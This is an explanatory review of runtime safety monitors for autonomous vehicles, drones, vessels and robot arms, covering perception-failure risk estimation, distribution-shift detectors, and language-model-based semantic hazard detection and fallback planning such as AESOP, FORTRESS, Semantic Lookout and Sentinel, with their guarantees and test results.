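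Pavone and colleagues at NVIDIA have worked on monitors that assess the consequences of an error. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) estimated the risk that a perception failure poses to a car's planned path, but their calculation was too slow to use while driving. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng, Pavone and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network, SPARQ, to approximate such a calculation. SPARQ takes in the perceived scene, the planned path, and another monitor's report of what perception may have missed. It rates the plan as safe, risky or safety-critical, and can select a better one if the plan is unsafe.

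To create training examples, Chakraborty and colleagues took recorded traffic scenes from Las Vegas and deleted a vehicle from what the car perceived. A planner chose a path through the incomplete scene, and they then scored that path with the vehicle put back. Deleting a vehicle far from the path didn't change the score, but deleting one directly ahead made the plan critical.

On scenes held back from training, SPARQ identified 92% of the safety-critical plans, and 72% of the plans it flagged were critical. The most cautious comparison method assumed that the missed vehicle might drive anywhere physically possible. It identified 99% of the critical plans, but only 30% of the plans it flagged were critical. SPARQ can rate about 256 plans in 0.024 seconds, fast enough for use in a moving car.

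SPARQ would stop a car less often, but it has no bound on missed dangers and depends on another monitor to report what perception has missed. Chakraborty and colleagues leave its robustness to distribution shift for future work. Engineers also could not simply use it as the alarm in fallback-safe MPC, because Theorem 1 requires an alarm at every perception fault, including harmless ones.

### Noticing that conditions have changed

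The laboratory has also built detectors that engineers could use to detect when a calibration is out of date. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, pair each new run with a randomly chosen old one and train a small network to predict which is more recent. The network can do no better than chance if conditions have not changed, so consistently correct predictions indicate a change.

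The detector keeps a running total that starts at 1. A correct guess multiplies the total by about 1.46 and a wrong guess by about 0.54, so if the network guesses no better than chance, the total stays the same on average. Such a quantity is called a martingale, and by a standard theorem, a non-negative martingale starting at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The detector raises an alert at 100, so the chance of a false alert is at most 1% over the whole period of use. In the laboratory's tests, it detected shifts up to eleven times as fast as an earlier method.

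Even if every guess is correct, the total takes 13 runs to pass 100. The detector therefore suits gradual changes over many runs, such as a camera lens slowly getting dirty. Luo and colleagues say it is not meant to trigger a fallback during a run, so it would not help an aircraft that meets freezing fog for the first time, though it may help later aircraft. They do not prove an upper limit on detection time, because a very small shift is hard to distinguish from none.

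After an alert, engineers need to know what to repair. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) run several of these detectors at once on different parts of the system. A worn camera, which needs replacing, changes the images but not the aircraft's typical distance from the centre line. A new airport changes both and requires more data and retraining. In simulated taxiing, their detectors identified a degraded camera after 15 samples on average and a new airport after 22, compared with 38 and 63 for an earlier method. Engineers would also have to recalibrate the fault alarm, which takes only a few dozen new faults if those are easy to obtain.

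Luo (2023) explains in *Sample-efficient uncertainty calibration for reliable autonomous systems*, a Stanford thesis that Pavone co-supervised, that the shift detector guarantees a limit on false alarms, while the danger alarm guarantees a limit on misses. Engineers need examples of failure to limit misses, but they can limit false alarms with only examples of normal operation, which are plentiful.

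In *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2025) chose to limit false alarms in a system that also triggers a fallback. In their method, SODA-MPC, several networks predict where a pedestrian will walk, and a car plans around the average prediction. Strong disagreement between the networks raises an alarm, and the car then avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed. In simulated crossings, this was safer than two controllers that also used conformal prediction but did not adapt to unfamiliar situations. The method needs no recorded failures, but it does not bound how often the networks agree on a wrong prediction. The fallback also requires the car to locate the pedestrian, so it would not help a robot whose perception had failed.

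Another approach is to adjust the threshold during operation. Lin and colleagues predict a vehicle's path and raise an alarm if the range of likely outcomes includes a collision. They use adaptive conformal prediction, which corrects the range after each step by the rule

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − *e*ₜ).

Here δ is the target error rate, δₜ is the setting at step *t*, and γ controls the size of the corrections. The error *e*ₜ is 1 if the true outcome fell outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise. Each error lowers the setting, which widens later ranges. The average error rate approaches δ however conditions change, so the guarantee needs no total variation term. Wider ranges cause more false alarms, and Lin and colleagues offset this by continuing to train the prediction model on new data.

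The guarantee concerns a long-run average, however. With a target of 10%, a starting value of 10% and γ = 0.05, the average is certain to be within one percentage point of the target only after 1,900 steps. The errors can also cluster. From that starting value, three could occur in a row before the range widens to cover every outcome, and they could come just when the vehicle is in danger. The rule also works only if the monitor can check after each step whether the prediction was right, and Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has error-free knowledge of the vehicle's state, the map and the obstacles. An aircraft whose camera network has failed in the rain lacks that knowledge, so it could not use the rule to correct its fault alarm.

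## Can language and vision models recognise a hazard and choose the fallback?

Suppose an air taxi is about to land on the roof of a burning building. Its vision system locates the landing pad to within a few centimetres, so a monitor that looks for perception faults would not raise an alarm. Sinha and colleagues use this example in their 2024 paper to explain why robots also need to detect semantic anomalies, which are scenes that are hazardous or confusing because of what they mean in context, even if the robot recognises every object correctly. Engineers could train a detector for burning roofs, but they couldn't train one for a hazard that nobody had thought of.

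In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues took the first step by using a vision model to describe a robot's surroundings in words and a language model to look for hazards in the description. Their test scenes included a billboard with a picture of a stop sign, which a self-driving car could mistake for a real one, and a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. A language model can often recognise such hazards from general knowledge, without examples of the failure. But it may take several seconds to answer, and the method did not specify what a moving robot should do in the meantime.

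### A fast check and a slow answer

AESOP, the system in the 2024 paper, is the direct successor to fallback-safe MPC. It combines a fast stage with a slow one. The fast stage runs at every step and checks whether the scene resembles those in which the robot has already operated safely. If it does not, the slow stage uses a language model to choose what the robot should do.

The fast stage uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Before the robot sets out, engineers embed descriptions of *N* ordinary scenes to get *e*₁, …, *e*_N. During operation, an object detector lists what the camera shows, and the model embeds this description as *e*. The simplest anomaly score is

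*s*(*e*) = −maxᵢ (*e*ᵢ · *e*) / (‖*e*ᵢ‖ ‖*e*‖).

The fraction is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. A scene identical to a past one therefore scores −1, and the score rises as the closest match becomes less similar. Sinha and colleagues used the five closest scenes instead of one in most of their experiments.

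Engineers set the threshold by scoring each ordinary scene against all the others and taking a chosen quantile of the scores. At the 95% quantile, about one ordinary scene in twenty would trigger the slow stage. Because the threshold comes only from ordinary scenes, it cannot guarantee a limit on the share of hazards the robot misses.

The slow stage gives the language model a description of the robot, its task, the scene and the available interventions. The model outputs 0 if the robot should continue, or a number from 1 to *d* to select one of *d* recovery sets, such as an empty field or a car park. The robot needs this second judgement because unfamiliar objects are often harmless.

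### Planning for a late answer

A correct answer can still come too late. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone flies at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. When the fast stage raises an alarm, the far edge of the last safe field is 20 metres ahead, and the language model takes 1.5 seconds to answer.

If the drone keeps its speed while it waits, it covers 15 metres, needs 10 more to stop, and stops 5 metres past the edge of the field. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared from the moment of the alarm, it covers 12.75 metres while waiting. It is then flying at 7 metres per second and can stop in another 4.9 metres, more than 2 metres before the edge.

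AESOP's planner makes the drone slow down in this way when necessary. As in fallback-safe MPC, the task plan and the fallback plans start with the same command. AESOP keeps one fallback plan for each available recovery set, and these fallback plans must also share their commands for the first *K* steps, where *K* is the maximum number of steps the language model may take to respond. After that, they may branch towards different recovery sets.

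After an alarm, the controller replans at every step with the same recovery sets, shortening the remaining wait by one step each time, so that every recovery option stays reachable until the answer arrives. The robot still makes progress on its task within those limits. If the answer is to continue, the robot returns to normal operation, which fallback-safe MPC could not do.

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner finds a solution at the first step, the robot will always satisfy its constraints and always have at least one recovery set within reach. After an alarm, the robot takes at most *T* + 1 steps, where *T* is the planning horizon, to reach the recovery set that the language model chose. The proof assumes that the model answers within *K* steps and that the robot can remain in the recovery sets.

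AESOP also assumes that the robot knows its state and motion model exactly, with no wind or estimation error. The 2023 controller allowed for both, so AESOP does not replace it.

The theorem does not cover whether the fast stage detects a hazard or the language model chooses well. If the fast stage raised no alarm, the air taxi could land on the burning roof and still satisfy every constraint, because the constraints describe only positions and speeds.

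### How well AESOP recognised hazards

The largest test of recognition used 18,400 written descriptions of what an air taxi might observe, such as a flying bird, which counted as ordinary, or a large swarming flock, which counted as an anomaly. With MPNet, an embedding model with only 110 million parameters, the fast stage classified 93% of the scenes correctly. GPT-4 classified 86% correctly when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it answered immediately. MPNet had an advantage in this comparison because its stored scenes covered almost every ordinary concept in the test, while GPT-4 had no such record. The fast stage was less accurate when its stored scenes covered fewer concepts.

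Sinha and colleagues tested separately whether language models could tell dangerous anomalies from harmless ones. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning was right 90% of the time, but it classified 11% of the dangerous anomalies as harmless. Llama 2, a much smaller model, was right 52% of the time, which is close to chance. A robot responds to a hazard only if both stages work, so the second stage's misses add to the first's. These results are for 2024 models, and newer ones may well do better.

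In 500 simulated drone flights with a dangerous anomaly, the planner always brought the drone to the landing area that the language model had chosen, which is consistent with the theorem. A version of fallback-safe MPC that kept recovery plans ready but did not allow for the wait succeeded in 23% of flights, and a planner that prepared no fallback succeeded in 15%. A flight counted as a success if the drone reached the chosen area, even if the area was a poor choice.

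The researchers also flew a real quadrotor that had to land on a red box. When another drone occupied the box, the quadrotor diverted to a blue one, and when drones occupied both, it flew to a holding zone. The fast stage flagged an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, but the language model classified it as harmless and the quadrotor carried on. Object detection and embedding took about 0.053 seconds on a computer small enough for a drone to carry, or nearly 20 checks a second. Querying GPT-4 over the internet with step-by-step reasoning took almost 19 seconds, 357 times as long.

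The quadrotor used the quicker GPT-3.5 Turbo for the slow stage. Sinha and colleagues timed 500 queries and set the maximum wait at 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of them. About one query in twenty would therefore take longer than the theorem assumes. None did during the flights, and the paper leaves open what the robot should do if an answer is late.

The driving tests used the 2023 billboard and truck scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. With Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter embedding model, the fast stage reached 95% accuracy, averaged over ordinary and anomalous scenes. GPT-4V, which worked directly from the images and reasoned step by step, reached 90%. But Mistral's result relied on the researchers supplying correct lists of objects. With the real object detector, accuracy was at most 70%.

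The detector was trained on real photographs and often misdescribed simulated images. It would call an ordinary stop sign "an image of a stop sign", so the monitor could not distinguish the sign from a picture of one, as it needed to. This is an example of the weakness in learned monitors that Kim and colleagues acknowledge in their position paper on modular guardrails.

Embedding the image directly with a model such as CLIP avoids the need for a detector. CLIP reached 90% accuracy when its stored scenes included the test routes. When they did not, it raised false alarms on 57% of ordinary scenes, apparently because it treated new scenery as an anomaly. The text-based check with Mistral and correct object lists had a false alarm rate of 19% on those routes.

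### Finding a fallback during operation

AESOP can send a drone only to places that engineers marked beforehand, and a car park that was empty when they marked it may be full of people when the drone needs it. FORTRESS, the 2025 system by Ganai and colleagues, uses foundation models to find destinations and to work out what to avoid on the way. It has three steps:

1. During normal operation, a vision-language model looks for places that match a general description, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs". It marks points in the camera image, and a depth sensor converts them into positions.
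2. A language model lists ways in which the robot could come to harm or cause it, such as "near human" or "high temperature". An embedding model then learns from safe scenes how close a description may come to each of these phrases before it counts as unsafe.
3. After an alarm, a planner searches for a path to one of the stored destinations that avoids obstacles and the surroundings of anything unsafe. If it finds none, it tries another destination.

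The models in the first two steps take several seconds each, and some take more than 15, so the robot runs them in advance and stores the results. In tests on a drone, checking whether a place was safe took 0.011 seconds and finding a path took 1.28 seconds on average.

Unlike fallback-safe MPC, FORTRESS searches for a fallback path only after the alarm, and it may not find one. A drone that can hover may have time for the search, but an aircraft that must keep moving may not. Ganai and colleagues prove that if the planner finds a path with enough clearance and the robot follows it closely enough, the robot will stay out of the regions that the models marked as unsafe. This guarantee is useful only if the models marked the right regions.

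Ganai and colleagues tested hazard recognition on written scenes for boats and cars, and on data from ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction. ANYmal had met people and ladders separately and could treat both as safe, but it had to recognise that a person on a ladder would be at risk if the robot came close. With the best embedding model for each setting, accuracy was 97% for boats and 90% for both cars and ANYmal. The best results from asking a reasoning model directly were 83% for boats, 86% for cars and 87% for ANYmal.

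The choice of embedding model mattered more than these figures show. On the ANYmal data, the three embedding models in the main comparison ranged from 66% to 90%, and the best one still missed 18% of the unsafe scenes. To choose between them, engineers would need labelled examples of hazards from the robot's own surroundings, and such examples are scarce.

In the CARLA simulator, a drone had to land on a roof in a city where some roofs held people, cars or fire engines. FORTRESS found and followed a safe path in more than 90% of trials. A planner based on AESOP, which searched for destinations in the same way but did not check for semantic hazards, sometimes landed near a rooftop party. Another comparison method avoided every detected object and often found nowhere to land.

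In a test with a real drone among model buildings, FORTRESS chose to land on a garden roof and avoided a roof on fire, one with a ladder and caution tape, and one with parked cars. Engineers still write the general descriptions of where to land. The method also keeps a fixed distance from each hazard, which works better for a parked car than for a spreading fire.

### A harbour vessel with a human in charge

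*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to small autonomous vessels. Most of the group works at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, and the coauthors include Sinha, Ganai and Pavone. Their design follows a draft International Maritime Organization code, which requires that an operator can take control at any moment and that the ship does not change its voyage plan without approval. In earlier experiments with inland vessels, operators needed more than 20 seconds to take over even in simple situations, so the vessel has to do something sensible in the meantime.

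Their system, *Semantic Lookout*, lets a vision-language model choose only among options that other software has checked. A separate network marks which parts of the camera image are water. The system then draws and numbers up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on the water and clear of obstacles. The model picks one or chooses to hold position. If it gives no valid answer, the vessel holds position. The vessel follows the chosen path at one knot, and the operator can override it with the joystick at any time.

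The tests used 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. An image-editing model generated the fires and signs. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.87 out of 1 for describing the hazard, its implications and a safe response, but took 59 seconds. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under 6 seconds. Another GPT-5 model graded each answer by comparing it with a human-written description.

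Choosing a specific path was harder. At least eleven people rated the options in each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if 60% of them approved of it. The best model, GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, answered three times per scene, and its majority choice was acceptable in 68% of scenes. A rule of always holding position was acceptable in 45%, and a rule of always taking the path furthest to starboard was acceptable in 50%. GPT-5 took about 16 seconds per answer.

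The model's advantage is plausible but uncertain. With 40 scenes, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of acceptable choices runs from 52% to 80% and overlaps the intervals for both simple rules. Christensen and colleagues also picked this model as the best of about twenty models and settings on the same scenes, which probably overstates its performance. Even so, the raters judged nearly a third of its choices unacceptable. Many failures stemmed from small or distant cues, such as a diver's flag that the models misidentified as an ordinary buoy.

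In the ten fire scenes, the researchers simulated the vessel's movement along the chosen path. After a minute it was on average 3.5 metres further from the fire, whereas keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer. Results on the chosen path ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away.

The group then made five runs on a real vessel with a diver's flag in the water. The model chose a path, the vessel began to follow it, and an operator on shore took over and brought it to the dock. A person raised each alert, so the runs did not test whether the system would have detected the flag. The model also took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and an attentive operator might have taken control sooner. A faster model would make the system more useful but somewhat less accurate.

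### Monitoring a learned policy

A robot arm that has learned a task from human demonstrations can also fail in a scene with no obvious hazard. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a monitor that Pavone helped develop for such robots. The learned policy plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first few and plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. Sentinel measures how much the overlapping parts differ and adds up the differences over the run. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold calibrated on successful runs, which limits false alarms under the same conditions but does not limit missed failures. A robot can also fail while its plans stay consistent, for instance by putting an object in the wrong place, so a vision-language model checks the video for lack of progress. Together the two detectors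 found 18% more failures than either did alone. Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), reports that they caught over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks.

Independent work supports the idea that indecisive movement is a warning sign. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, compared simple signals from the motor commands of three types of learned policy in simulation. The best signal was how often the commands reversed direction. It scored between 0.79 and 0.93 at separating failed runs from successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting speed-limit violations, a common safety check, scored between 0.41 and 0.69.

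Sentinel compares batches of sampled plans, which takes far more computation than counting reversals. Gupta did not test Sentinel, so the study does not show which method is more accurate. Gupta also computed the signals over whole runs, so it is unclear how early a monitor could raise the alarm. Any monitor that checks only a robot's movements would miss one that moves smoothly towards the wrong object. For such failures, Gupta recommends monitoring the task itself, as Sentinel's vision-language model does.
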